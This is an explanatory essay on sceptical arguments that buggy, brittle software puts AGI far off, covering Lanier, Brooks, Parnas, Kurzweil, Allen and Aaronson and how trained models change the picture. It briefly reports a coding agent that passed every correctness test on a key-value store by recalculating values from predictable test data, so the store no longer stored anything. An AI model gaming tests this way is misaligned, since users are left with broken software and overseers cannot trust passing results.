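# The sceptical case that software engineering is far from artificial general intelligence

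## What is the sceptics' argument, and which predictions does it target?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Since the 1990s, some researchers and inventors have predicted that it will arrive within decades, and more recently within years. Many programmers and computer scientists doubt these predictions because of their own experience with software. They argue that software breaks easily, that most programs do one kind of job, and that programming tools have never removed the need for somebody who knows what the program is for. Sceptics have argued along these lines since at least 2000, when the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published an essay on the subject. They now apply the argument to AI systems that write code.

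### An exchange in 2010

In 2010, a user called multifoliaterose posted *The Importance of Self-Doubt* on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the future of AI. The post criticised the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the risks of superhuman AI. In the comments, users argued over whether such AI was near.

One commenter argued that nothing would outdo the smartest human any time soon. As an example, the commenter imagined an AI that wrote excellent code from formal specifications (exact statements of what a program must do) but knew too little about the real world to know what code to write. People would find it useful, but they would still have to work out which problems needed solving. The commenter thought that building an AI that could do that too would take the whole world generations, and that no single team would manage it in years or decades.

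An opponent answered that nobody was proposing to tackle the physical world with a glorified compiler (a compiler translates code into instructions a machine can run). People working on AGI, the opponent said, wanted a system that could learn and had some means of acting on the world, and they expected it to become competent roughly as a newborn grows into an adult. Another opponent saw no fundamental difficulty in getting a machine to learn about the world, arguing that researchers had already formalised the components of human reasoning. This opponent thought the rest would take hard work by tens of thousands of people and the power of networked computers.

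The sceptic admitted that the comments did not strongly justify the claim about generations, and could not, since it is hard to prove a negative. The opponent who favoured the learning agent also admitted having no good way to estimate how hard one would be to build, apart from hints in biology. Brains took a very long time to evolve, which suggests elaborate machinery, while symbolic language seems to have appeared quickly. Language ought therefore to be the easy part once a robust nonverbal mind exists. AI developers have since worked in roughly the reverse order, building systems that produce fluent language and working code but have little competence in the physical world.

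### The argument in four steps

The sceptic's example is one piece of a longer argument, which runs as follows.

1. People would have to build AGI as software.
2. The software people build is unreliable and narrow.
3. Tools that automate programming do not supply what is missing.
4. Predictions of AGI within two or three decades therefore deserve little credence.

Hardly anyone in these debates disputes that AGI would be software, but they disagree about how much code it would take. In August 2010 the biologist PZ Myers attacked the inventor Ray Kurzweil for using the size of the human genome to estimate how much code a brain would need. The argument continued in the comments under *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, where people put the estimate at about 50 megabytes. Kurzweil's defenders reasoned that DNA carries the inherited design of the brain, so its length sets a ceiling on the information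 a designer must provide. An objector replied that DNA relies on a great deal of chemistry, and that a program might need far more code to reproduce what the chemistry does. One commenter thought a human-like intelligence could probably fit in under 50 megabytes of compressed code, but was much less confident that the first one people wrote would be that small. This distinction matters for predicting when AGI will arrive, because a short program may exist and still take a very long time to find.

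The charge that software is unreliable applies to how people have built it so far, and that could change. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, can rule out whole classes of fault. The obstacles to using it have been the amount of existing code and the small number of developers trained in the tools. *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time*, an essay on the coming economics of software engineering, argues that formal methods still have an important place in software engineering. But a proof covers only what somebody thought to specify, and a program that meets a mistaken specification will still do the wrong thing.

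The claim about programming tools rests on that difficulty. In the 1950s, Fortran let scientists write something close to ordinary mathematics, which a compiler turned into machine instructions. COBOL and many later languages were promoted with similar promises. Each let people work at a higher level of abstraction, but none did away with programmers, because somebody still had to say precisely what the program should do. A client who can say it precisely enough has already done much of the programming. The sceptic of 2010 took this pattern to its limit by imagining a perfect translator from specification to code and asking what work would remain.

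80,000 Hours (2025), a careers-advice organisation that itself thinks AGI could come soon, described a newer form of the same doubt. Some critics hold that scaling (training larger models with more data and computing power) has brought serious gains only in fields such as software engineering, where tasks are clearly defined and people can often check the results quickly. The organisation gave the example of medicine, where AI systems can already make an accurate diagnosis, but guiding a patient through six months of treatment and responding as their needs change is a different kind of work.

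Even if all of this is right, the conclusion about dates also requires the premise that whatever is missing will take decades to supply. The opponents in 2010 disputed this premise. If a machine can learn what people want and how the world works, programmers do not have to write that knowledge down, and the long record of disappointing programming tools is little evidence about dates. Neither side had a measurement of how hard such learning would be.

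### Impossible, far off, or unproven

People who reject AGI forecasts may mean quite different things, and a reply to one of them often misses the others.

The boldest position is that AGI is impossible. The human brain is an awkward counterexample, because it is a physical system with general intelligence, so defenders of this position have to explain why no artificial system could do the same. The programmers' argument doesn't help them, because bad software is evidence about the present skill of the people who write it, not about what machines can do.

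A more common view is that AGI is possible but far off. The sceptic of 2010 held this view, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson held a milder form of it. Aaronson (2012) recommended Yudkowsky's writings to a correspondent but doubted that AI has a single "key", or that anyone would discover one soon.

The LessWrong user rwallace proposed a general theory behind this view in *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom* (2010), "foom" being the forum's slang for a sudden runaway growth in intelligence. According to rwallace, each doubling of resources brings about the same improvement. For example, doubling a chess program's computing power adds a roughly constant number of rating points. Similarly, a programmer can do noticeably more in two years than in one, but adding a single day to a year of work makes no noticeable difference to the program. On this theory, work on AGI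 should advance slowly, and rwallace, who said he was doing such work himself, reported that progress was indeed slow.

A reader could accept rwallace's curve entirely and still expect AGI soon. If every doubling brings the same step forward, the pace depends on how fast the doublings come, and 80,000 Hours attributes the rapid progress of recent years to growing computing power, steady gains in efficiency and billions in investment. A commenter under the essay pointed out that new ideas can replace a great many doublings, and gave the example of RSA-129, a 129-digit number that cryptographers had published as a factoring challenge. Estimates that assumed only faster computers put the time needed at hundreds of years or more, but better algorithms cut that to less than two decades.

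The most modest sceptical position is that the forecasters have not given good enough reasons to believe them. Another commenter under *The Importance of Self-Doubt* compared AI with asteroids. Asteroids have caused mass extinctions before, so nobody can dispute the basic premise of a plan to deflect them, whereas the fear of superhuman AI rested on a series of inferences. The commenter thought the weakest was the claim that human-level AI is feasible, and deliberately wrote "feasible" rather than "possible". Defenders of Yudkowsky's institute replied that past data cannot be applied straightforwardly to an unprecedented technology. That is fair, but it leaves confident predictions of an early date and of a late date equally unsupported. Finding the forecasters' reasons weak is grounds for uncertainty, but a sceptic who says "not for fifty years" needs separate reasons. In 2010 another participant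 in the exchange made this complaint, saying that most people gave the slow scenario some probability but the sceptic seemed far too sure of it.

### What the forecasts are about

Some of the disagreement comes from how people define AGI. 80,000 Hours defines it by results, as AI with general intelligence that can reliably replace people on a wide range of tasks. Researchers who took up the term in the 2000s tended to define it by capacity, as a system with some self-understanding and autonomy that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. A company might train a model at great expense for one occupation after another until it could replace most office workers. That model would meet the first definition but not the second if it couldn't learn anything new unaided. A system with the learning ability of a bright infant would fit the capacity definition but could not hold a job.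 Forecasters who give different years for AGI may therefore be predicting different kinds of system.

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or a similar milestone, will arrive. Forecasters usually state it as a median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A median of 2045 is compatible with both a one-in-ten chance of AGI by 2030 and a fair chance of no AGI before 2100. A statement that AGI "could" arrive by some year is weaker than a median. In 2025, for example, 80,000 Hours argued that AGI could arrive by 2030 but granted in the same article that there was a good chance it would not.

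The sceptics' experience comes mostly from hand-written programs, where a person chose every instruction. Current AI systems are trained models. Engineers write a comparatively short program containing billions of adjustable numbers and give it examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to bring the output closer to what the engineers want. In later rounds, the procedure strengthens whatever led to success at a task. Nobody writes the rules the finished model uses to complete a sentence or repair a bug. The sceptic's opponents in 2010, who described AI as learning systems rather than tools, better anticipated how it would develop. Lessons from hand-written software may therefore not carry over to trained models, for better or worse. A trained model can cope with a misspelt request that would halt an ordinary program, but its makers have no line of code to inspect when it goes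 wrong.

A coding agent is such a model working on software over many steps with little human help. It reads the existing files, makes a change, runs the program, looks at the error messages and tries again. Developers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In a typical coding benchmark, each task includes a description of the desired change and a set of automatic tests, and the score is the share of tasks where the agent's code passes the tests. A person has already chosen and described each task, which is the part of the work the sceptic of 2010 expected machines to be unable to do.

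### How "short" changed its meaning

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted machines with human-level intelligence in 2029, twenty-four years ahead. These were bold forecasts at the time, and programmers who called AGI predictions reckless were thinking of timelines about this long. By June 2025, when 80,000 Hours wrote of AGI by 2030, a short timeline meant less than five years.

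Between 2005 and 2025, enthusiasts hardly changed the year in which they expected AGI, though their definitions varied, so the predicted wait shrank mainly because twenty years passed. Sceptics changed their views much more. 80,000 Hours recalled that people used to argue over whether AGI was possible this century, and said that by 2025 they were arguing over whether it was a few years away or thirty. Many who dismissed imminent AGI still expected it within a couple of decades, though the median forecasts in surveys of researchers are mostly later. A forecast of thirty years is now considered sceptical, but it was an enthusiast's forecast when Vinge made it in 1993. Any claim that short timelines are wrong must therefore include a year and a definition of AGI.

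As of December 2026, coding agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or longer. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. It has also settled famous open problems in mathematics. The tool that the sceptic imagined in 2010 now exists, and it accepts requests in everyday English, with no formal specification. The debate is now about how far such systems can be trusted with the work, and whether they can figure out for themselves what needs doing.

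## Does buggy software count against predictions of machine intelligence?

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, argued in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) that the poor state of software was a strong reason to doubt forecasts of machine intelligence. He was attacking a group of beliefs he had met among his colleagues. The most dramatic was that computers would soon, perhaps around 2020, become far more intelligent than people and master the physical world. Some of his objections concerned philosophical questions, such as whether a computer could have experiences, but he asked readers to judge his argument about real computers separately.

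### Why faster computers might not be enough

Lanier accepted the hardware forecasts. He took Moore's law to mean that the computing speed a given sum buys doubles about every year and a half. Twenty doublings take thirty years and multiply speed by about a million, so he expected many of his readers to live to see a cheap computer a million times faster than his own.

Lanier thought that people who expected such a computer to produce a mind were confusing real computers with ideal ones. An ideal computer runs any program exactly as written, whereas a real one breaks down, sometimes for reasons nobody can work out, and is hard to improve. If computers are to design their own successors, somebody has to write the software that starts the process, and he saw no evidence that people could.

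Lanier's main reason for thinking that speed would not help was that software is what he called brittle, meaning that it tends to fail outright after a small fault or change. A bridge with one loose bolt usually stays up, but one wrong character can stop a program from running at all. In *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me*, Lanier (2003) suggested that brittleness comes from protocols, the exact agreements by which parts of a program exchange data. The meaning of a piece of data depends entirely on its place in an agreed sequence, so both sides have to follow the agreement perfectly. Programmers can manage this in small programs but not in large ones, which is why beginners get a misleadingly good impression of programming.

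The problem gets worse as a program grows, because more of it consists of pieces that other people wrote earlier for other purposes, and programmers spend more of their time on subtle mismatches between the pieces. Planning ahead could make the work easier for later programmers, but it is slow and expensive. Lanier blamed some of the hurry on Moore's law, since companies keep revising their software to use each new generation of hardware.

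The computation many algorithms need also grows faster than their input. If it grows with the square of the amount of data, ten times as much data means a hundred times as much work, so a computer that is ten times faster still takes ten times as long.

Around 1990, Lanier had a program on his laptop that let him search his files by content, and it took about an hour to read through them all and build an index. By 2000 he had a far faster laptop with far more storage, but he had to leave the indexing program running overnight. He put much of the delay down to disks, whose capacity had grown faster than the computer's ability to read from them. If a disk holds a hundred times as much and the computer reads it ten times as fast, an hour's work takes ten hours. The example shows that a faster processor can leave people waiting just as long, but it doesn't show that the program had become worse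 at its job, because the new laptop was presumably indexing many more files.

Lanier's last point was that software and living things both have some layers that change quickly and others that hardly change. In software, applications change quickly, while the operating system beneath them hardly changes. Some of his colleagues hoped that a neural network running on Linux would grow until it had a flash of insight and rewrote Linux. Lanier replied that in every known case, a layer that can change fast cannot change very much. Germs, for example, soon become resistant to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

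He saw no evidence that hardware was improving fast enough under Moore's law to overcome these problems without further intellectual achievements that nobody could foresee, which leaves open the possibility that somebody might make them. He forecast instead that hardware would keep improving while software stayed mediocre, until almost everyone alive was maintaining computers on "a planet of helpdesks".

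He restated the argument in Cato Unbound, an online journal of essays and replies. In *Kicking Off the Conversation* (2006), he wrote that repairing digital systems might take centuries. But in his lead essay, *The Gory Antigora* (2006), he granted that if anyone eliminated brittleness, the very rapid technological takeoff he was mocking would become possible, or even likely. His scepticism therefore depended on brittleness being very hard to fix.

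### Human error or the nature of software?

Lanier asked whether software is unwieldy only because people make mistakes, or whether it is inherently so. He wrote that if the forecasts of machine intelligence had any credibility at all, this was the most important question about the future of humanity. His only support for the second answer was an analogy with evolution, which has had billions of years to improve its methods and is still slow.

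The computer scientist Fred Brooks had already given a fuller answer in *No Silver Bullet* (1986), which divided the difficulties of building software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulty is devising the program's ideas, such as what data it needs, how the data relate to each other and what the program should do with them. Accidental difficulties come from expressing those ideas in a programming language and getting them to run on the available machines. Brooks took the terms from Aristotle, so "accidental" here means incidental to the task.

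If a fraction *a* of the effort is accidental, removing that fraction multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*), so a tenfold gain requires nine tenths of the effort to be accidental. Brooks wrote that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain, which would mean that at least four fifths of the earlier effort had been accidental. He doubted that nine tenths of the remaining effort was accidental, so he predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

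Brooks gave four reasons why the essential part is hard:

- Software is complex for its size. Programmers merge parts that are alike, so a bigger program has more different parts, and they interact.
- It has to conform to the arbitrary rules of institutions and of other systems, which different people designed at different times.
- It keeps changing, because users find new purposes for a successful program and it outlives the machine it first ran on.
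- Nobody can draw it, since it has no shape in space as a building does.

Lanier's complaints include both essential and accidental difficulties. His trouble with old code mostly comes from what Brooks called conformity and change, so it is essential. The overnight indexing is accidental, since a faster disk would fix it. Brittleness is harder to classify. Brooks blamed unreliability on complexity, because nobody can list all the states a large program might get into, but he didn't argue that a small fault must have large effects.

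A programmer with nearly fifty years' experience, writing in The New Atlantis in the mid-2000s, gave the opposite answer and blamed software bugs entirely on people. He argued that software is easier to test and repair than any machine because it never wears out and always responds the same way to the same input under the same conditions. He thought it was full of bugs because customers won't pay for anything better. He guessed that Microsoft Word, which cost around $200, would have cost nearer $2,000 if Microsoft had debugged it thoroughly, and admitted that he probably wouldn't have bought it at that price.

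Price may well explain many bugs in finished products, but it doesn't explain the difficulty of what Brooks considered the hardest part of building software, deciding exactly what to build. Brooks thought that clients cannot specify a modern program completely and correctly until they have tried some versions of it. He expected little from AI for the same reason. A computer that understood speech, for example, would help people say what they wanted from a program, but the hard part was deciding what to say.

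*The Specification Paradox* (2026) and *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) apply Fred Brooks's distinction between accidental and essential difficulty to AI systems that write code. Both argue that these systems reduce accidental work but not the essential difficulty of working out what users need and choosing between conflicting aims.

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps each item under a name and returns it on request. The agent made it six times faster, and the result passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored anything. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the new program recalculated each value when it was needed. Nobody had thought to write down that a store must keep what its users put in it,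 and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't either. They argue that written requirements always fall short of what people want, and that any model of the conditions a program will meet falls short of the real ones. Even a mathematical proof that the program meets its requirements doesn't close either gap.

Human programmers face the same gaps. They cope by asking questions, trying out early versions and knowing without being told that a database should store data. A machine that did all this as well as they do would be a competent engineer, even if it sometimes built the wrong thing, as they do. Brooks's distinction explains why turning specifications into code is only part of the job, as the LessWrong sceptic also argued in 2010, but it gives no reason why a machine could never do the rest.

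### A missile shield that nobody could test

Before Lanier, the computer scientist David Parnas had argued that unreliable software put the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) out of reach. SDI followed President Reagan's call in March 1983 for a system that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. Parnas, who had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft, joined a panel that advised on its computing. He resigned in June 1985 and submitted eight short essays explaining why nobody would be able to trust the system. The essays appeared together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

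Parnas began by noting that continuous functions describe most traditional engineering products, such as bridges or amplifiers. A small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so an engineer who tests a few conditions can be fairly sure about the conditions in between. A computer moves between separate states, and changing one bit may put it in a completely different state. This is less of a problem for computer hardware because it consists of many copies of small circuits, each of which engineers can test exhaustively. Software has little such repetition and far more states. Parnas considered this a fundamental difference that better technology would not remove.

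Parnas explained how people nevertheless come to rely on a great deal of software. Programmers work by trial and error, and managers release a program once the rate of new errors has fallen to an acceptable level. Users then find more errors, which programmers fix. He mentioned programmers flying to Navy ships by helicopter to make repairs. This process would not work for a missile shield, because its designers could not know what the enemy's weapons and decoys would look like, nobody could test it under realistic conditions, and a nuclear attack would be over before anyone could correct a fault. Parnas said that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect twenty years of research to change that.

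John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, drafted a rebuttal that summer. His *Statement on SDI* (1985) denied that any principle of computer science limits how many lines of correct code people can write. His counterexample was AT&T's program for switching telephone calls. He gave its size as close to 50 million lines, but as about 10 million instructions in a second set of drafts, *Computing for SDI* (1985). According to these drafts, the program worked when AT&T turned it on, although the company had never tested it from end to end. McCarthy thought that simulated attacks and computer-checked proofs could replace testing in a real battle. He also accused his colleagues of exaggerating the relevance of their expertise because they opposed the project.

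The United States never built the shield Reagan had asked for, so the dispute was never settled by a test. Testing is an issue again with Golden Dome, a new American missile-defence programme. A critic quoted in Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?* complained that the programme is exempt from the usual "fly before you buy" rules.

McCarthy was right that no theorem ruled out the program, but Parnas's argument didn't depend on one. It depended on the requirement that an unusually large program work the first time, against an opponent trying to make it fail. People trying to create AGI don't face that requirement, because they can build a system, watch it fail and try again as often as their resources allow. Parnas's argument is therefore much more relevant to whether anyone should trust an AGI with something irreversible than to when one might exist.

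### Kurzweil's reply

Lanier had singled out Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, and Kurzweil defended them the following year in *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001). He began with what he called the "engineer's pessimism", a phrase he credited to his colleague Lucas Hendrich. He argued that people who spend their days on the difficulties of a present problem often fail to see where their field is heading.

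His example was the human genome. As he told it, biochemists heard in 1985 of a plan to transcribe the whole genome in fifteen years, when they had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it. At that rate the job would take 10,000 years, and even with the improvements they could foresee, it seemed likely to take hundreds. But if output doubled every year, the job would be finished during the fourteenth year. After ten years only about a tenth would be done, and the project would still look hopeless to anyone who ignored the doubling.

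The calculation works because biochemists knew the length of the genome and could count how much they had sequenced. Nobody in 2001 could say what fraction of the software for a mind already existed, or whether that fraction was growing. Kurzweil also chose his examples after they had succeeded. They show how an engineer can be too pessimistic, but not whether engineers usually are, which would have to be judged from their record as forecasters.

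Kurzweil also disputed Lanier's account of software, writing that complex programs are not always brittle. He cited systems that monitor patients in critical care and software that lands aircraft. He knew of no crash that automatic landing software had caused, and said that the same was not true of human pilots. These examples refute the idea that all complex software must be unreliable. However, a landing system has one job, and its makers can justify spending a great deal to get it right. Lanier could have accepted the example and still doubted that anyone could build a general-purpose mind the same way.

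Kurzweil responded to the slow laptop example by suggesting that Lanier try working on a fifteen-year-old computer. He said software stays slow because people keep asking it to do more. In 1985 a speech-recognition package cost $5,000, recognised 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not follow continuous speech. By 2001 a $50 package recognised 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could follow continuous speech.

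Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software developers doubles about every six years, a 32-fold gain over thirty years. He also estimated that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling about every year, which would multiply it roughly a billionfold over the same period. So he agreed with Lanier that software improves much more slowly than hardware, but disagreed about whether it improves fast enough.

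He supported the six-year figure with his own experience. He said that three or four people could now do in a few months work that, 25 years earlier, had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. If four people could do in three months what had taken twelve people a year, productivity had risen twelvefold, doubling about every seven years. That is close to his estimate, but it comes from one entrepreneur's memory of his own companies, and it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the essential part of the work.

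Kurzweil's strongest point was that people would not have to write the software of intelligence by hand. His own field, pattern recognition, uses what he called self-organising methods, including neural networks. A designer sets up a fairly simple system, and exposure to data gives it complicated behaviour that the designer could not have predicted. Kurzweil thought such methods could make a system more complex without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic. He took the brain as his model. He estimated that the genome holds about 23 million bytes of useful information and that describing the brain's connections would take a million times as much, and concluded that most of the wiring must come from randomness and experience.

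The brain is also a counterexample to Lanier's complaint about algorithms. Its connections work at least ten million times more slowly than electronic circuits, yet it copes with the world in real time by doing a vast number of things at once, so its methods are evidently computationally feasible.

These arguments were meant to support a schedule. Lanier had given 2020 as the date of the great transformation. Kurzweil replied that by 2020 he expected only that $1,000 would buy hardware equal to the brain, and that the software would follow in about 2030. He planned to get much of the design by studying the brain in detail. He expected machine intelligence to dominate human intelligence by perhaps 2040 or 2050.

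### Is biology any less brittle?

In his 2006 essay, Lanier contrasted software with DNA. Everybody has different genes, but few people have serious birth defects. Most small changes to DNA do little or nothing, so evolution can try them out and keep the useful ones. Small changes to software too often cause crashes, and he thought observers learn nothing from the crashes.

Eric Raymond, a programmer and advocate of open-source software, called this a howler in *Reply to Lanier*, published in Cato Unbound. A single mutation in a fruit fly's homeobox genes, which set its body plan, can have drastic effects. People think biology is robust, he argued, because they don't see most of the failures, which die in the womb. He also thought Lanier was blaming software in general for the faults of Microsoft Windows. Users of Linux and Apple's computers had much less trouble, which suggested to him that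 making software robust was a difficult engineering problem, not a mystery.

Lanier conceded that some mutations are deadly, but replied that the important point was that so many others are survivable and similar to one another. In any system that improves by feedback, small changes must have small effects often enough for feedback to distinguish better versions from worse ones. He claimed that software as people knew it did not meet this condition, because small changes had big effects too often.

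This is a better argument than the one Raymond attacked. It requires biology to be only smooth enough to adapt, not smooth throughout, and it includes a condition that a kind of software would have to meet to escape brittleness.

### What carries over to trained neural networks

In a neural network, the kind of trained model behind today's coding agents, slightly changing one of the adjustable numbers, known as weights, usually changes the output only slightly. The training procedure can therefore calculate which small changes to the weights would reduce the error, make them, and repeat. Random changes to the text of an ordinary program would mostly break it, and it would be hard to tell from the result what to try next.

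Lanier partly foresaw this. In his 2003 essay, he proposed replacing exact protocols with pattern recognition, which makes guesses, improves them through feedback and tolerates constant small errors. He hoped to build large systems whose parts would recognise and interpret each other without perfectly matching codes. A coding agent does something similar when it reads an error message from an unfamiliar tool and works out what input the tool requires. Lanier also warned that research on brittleness produces many promising partial results that turn out to be useless. Trained networks have gone well beyond that stage, and given what he conceded in 2006, their success removes much of his reason for ruling out rapid progress. Their success also vindicates Kurzweil's bet on self-organising methods.

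Parnas trusted continuous functions because they hold no hidden surprises, but neural networks often surprise people even though their calculations are close to continuous. One reason is that a continuous function can be very steep. Researchers have made image-recognition networks give the wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Another reason is that a language model has to turn its calculations into words. It scores every possible next word and picks one. If two words have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one it picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. In a program, it might write "less than" instead of "less than or equal to".

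Networks also tend to fail less visibly than ordinary programs. Krentsel and colleagues note that coding agents routinely call on software packages that do not exist. An ordinary program that asked for a missing package would stop with an error. But attackers have learned to register the invented names in advance, so the agent's program may run and install whatever they have put there. Parnas complained that one never knew when the rule-of-thumb AI programs of 1985 would fail. That complaint fits trained networks better than Lanier's complaint about crashes does.

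Coding agents write code as brittle as anyone's, but crashes are useful to them because they show that something needs repair. Researchers can measure how often the agents end up with correct code.

Old code is less of a burden inside a model than Lanier might have expected, because developers can train a new model from scratch and discard the old weights. It is still a burden everywhere else. For example, an AI agent working for a bank has to fit its changes into programs that people wrote decades ago. Models also depend on ordinary software. Krentsel and colleagues describe how a program for graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models, could pass all its tests and work well until an update to the chip's driver left it with too little memory.

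Steep growth in computation is also still a problem. A standard language model compares each word with all the words before it, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Developers have dealt with this by buying more hardware and finding more efficient methods. The problem makes progress expensive but has not stopped it so far.

Lanier's claim about layers has held up worst. Companies mostly train AI models on computers running Linux, the system he was disappointed to see programmers still using in 2000. Neural networks went from recognising handwritten digits to writing working programs while the operating system they ran on stayed recognisably the same.

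## Must people understand intelligence before they can build it?

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity" around 2045, the point at which machines become so much more intelligent than people that nobody can foresee what follows. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) accepted that this might happen one day but thought it would be "a very long time coming". They argued from how little scientists knew about the mind, rather than from the way people write programs, as Lanier had.

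### The complexity brake

Kurzweil relied on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that information technology improves exponentially. Allen and Greaves objected that this law only describes past progress and might stop holding at any time. They added that even if hardware kept improving, a faster computer would just run the same software faster.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), by a group that studies AI forecasting, reconstructs the argument in roughly these steps:

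1. Human-level AI requires the right software as well as the hardware.
2. People could get that software by understanding the brain in scientific detail, by copying a brain, or by designing something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045.
4. Nobody is likely to copy a brain by 2045, because even a good scan is useless without knowledge of how the parts behave.
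5. AI researchers are unlikely to design an equivalent from scratch by 2045, because they are far from doing so and their progress is not exponential.
6. Human-level AI is therefore unlikely by 2045.

The "complexity brake" slows progress in steps 3 to 5. Allen and Greaves claimed that the further scientists go in understanding a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Breakthroughs come irregularly, and a new one can force researchers to reconsider what they thought they had settled. Allen and Greaves conceded that the slowdown would end one day, since the brain has a finite number of neurons and obeys the laws of physics.

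Allen and Greaves argued, in a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one would also have to know how everything works together. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning allows people to model and simulate systems they do not understand. That is true when people know how a system's parts behave, but Allen and Greaves doubted that anyone knew enough about the parts of a brain.

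They pointed to the AI of their day as evidence against designing a mind from scratch. In a passage quoted in Fookeer's *Is the Singularity Problem Just Fiction?*, they noted that a program that played excellent chess could not use its skill in other games. They also noted that the best medical diagnosis programs held immensely detailed knowledge of the human body but could not work out that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance.

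AI Impacts objected that none of this shows when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Ruling out its arrival by a given date requires an estimate of both how much work remains and how fast it is progressing, and the essay gave neither for brain science or for AI. Even slow progress could reach a distant goal in 34 years. The group also noted that people with at least as much expertise disagreed about the pace, and concluded that the question was open.

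Step 5 is also weak because the complexity brake concerns explaining natural systems. It slows AI researchers only if they must explain intelligence before they can build it. Allen and Greaves believed they must, writing that "we can't create the software" without a scientifically deep understanding of cognition.

### Kurzweil's second defence

A week later, Kurzweil (2011) replied in *Kurzweil responds: Don't underestimate the Singularity*, complaining that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book. Kurzweil had written the book to answer such criticisms, including the charge that software was "stuck in the mud" while hardware advanced rapidly.

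Kurzweil used an analogy from thermodynamics to answer the objection that his law was not a law of physics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the gas as a whole behaves predictably. He argued that individual research projects are likewise unpredictable, while the overall trend is smooth. When one technology reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, researchers are under pressure to find the next. But the smooth trends he cited were in the capacity and cost of information technology, while Allen and Greaves were talking about knowledge of the mind, for which nobody had a comparable measure.

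His best argument against the complexity brake was again that the genome is far too small to hold a separate design for every circuit in the brain. This time he concluded that most of the brain must consist of repeated patterns, and he counted about a billion pattern-recognising mechanisms in the cortex. He granted that experience adds a great deal of information, but an AI system can learn from experience too.

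*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a post on the blog Al Fin that quoted both essays, warned Kurzweil against confusing the cerebellum, with its billions of repeated patterns, with the more complicated cerebrum. The genome argument also does little to solve the neuroscientist's problem of explaining an adult brain. Decades of experience have shaped that brain, and its wiring can be far harder to understand than the genetic instructions it grew from. Someone who wants to build a mind may need only the equivalent of those instructions, though even they may be hard to find.

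Kurzweil denied that he meant to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He wanted neuroscientists to work out what its parts do so that AI researchers could use the same methods. He also noted in passing that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things, and this point turned out to matter more than his plans for brain scanning.

The journalist Daniel Honan later wrote about the quarrel for Big Think. According to Honan, Kurzweil attributed Allen's objections to "scientist's pessimism", which is similar to the engineer's pessimism he had found in Lanier. Kurzweil said that scientists absorbed in the next set of problems cannot take seriously a description of technology ten generations away. Allen compared engineering a brain to a medieval blacksmith's attempt to reverse-engineer a jet engine.

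### Aaronson's centuries

Three years before that exchange, Scott Aaronson read Kurzweil's book and reached a much more pessimistic estimate than Allen and Greaves later did. His *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) hardly mentions buggy software, except in a joke that the singularity, if it came, would suffer frequent outages and terrible customer service.

Aaronson's main reason came from theoretical computer science, where people can often state a problem precisely and still have no idea how to solve it. Researchers there learn to look for an easier question that they would have to answer first. Aaronson thought human-level AI had many such prerequisites, and that nobody could say much about how far away it was. His own AI research, programming robots to play football at Cornell, had taught him a lot about making robots pass a ball but little about the nature of intelligence. He said that if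 he had to guess, human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He argued that a problem feels very hard to anyone who doesn't know the solution, however close the solution is. Heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy, he wrote, looked fifty years off or impossible a hundred years before they were achieved, and still did five years before. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, could think of a few human goals that had taken centuries of steady work, but essentially none that had taken millennia.

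Aaronson's main reason supports declining to give a date, and it doesn't fit well with his guess of centuries. He made clear that the guess rested on his impression of the field. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his reply doesn't support an early date either. Both left open whether researchers would have to answer the easier questions first. Mathematicians usually do, because a proof can't have missing steps, but engineers can sometimes get a machine to work before they can explain it.

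### Training without a theory of the skill

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, works in that order. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text, which for simplicity can be treated as the next word. If the model gives the correct word a probability *p*, its error is −ln *p*. The error is about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1 and about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5, so a lower error means a better prediction. For each weight *w*, the training procedure calculates the slope of the error, which is how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then makes the change

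*w* → *w* − *η* × slope,

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats this on an enormous quantity of text.

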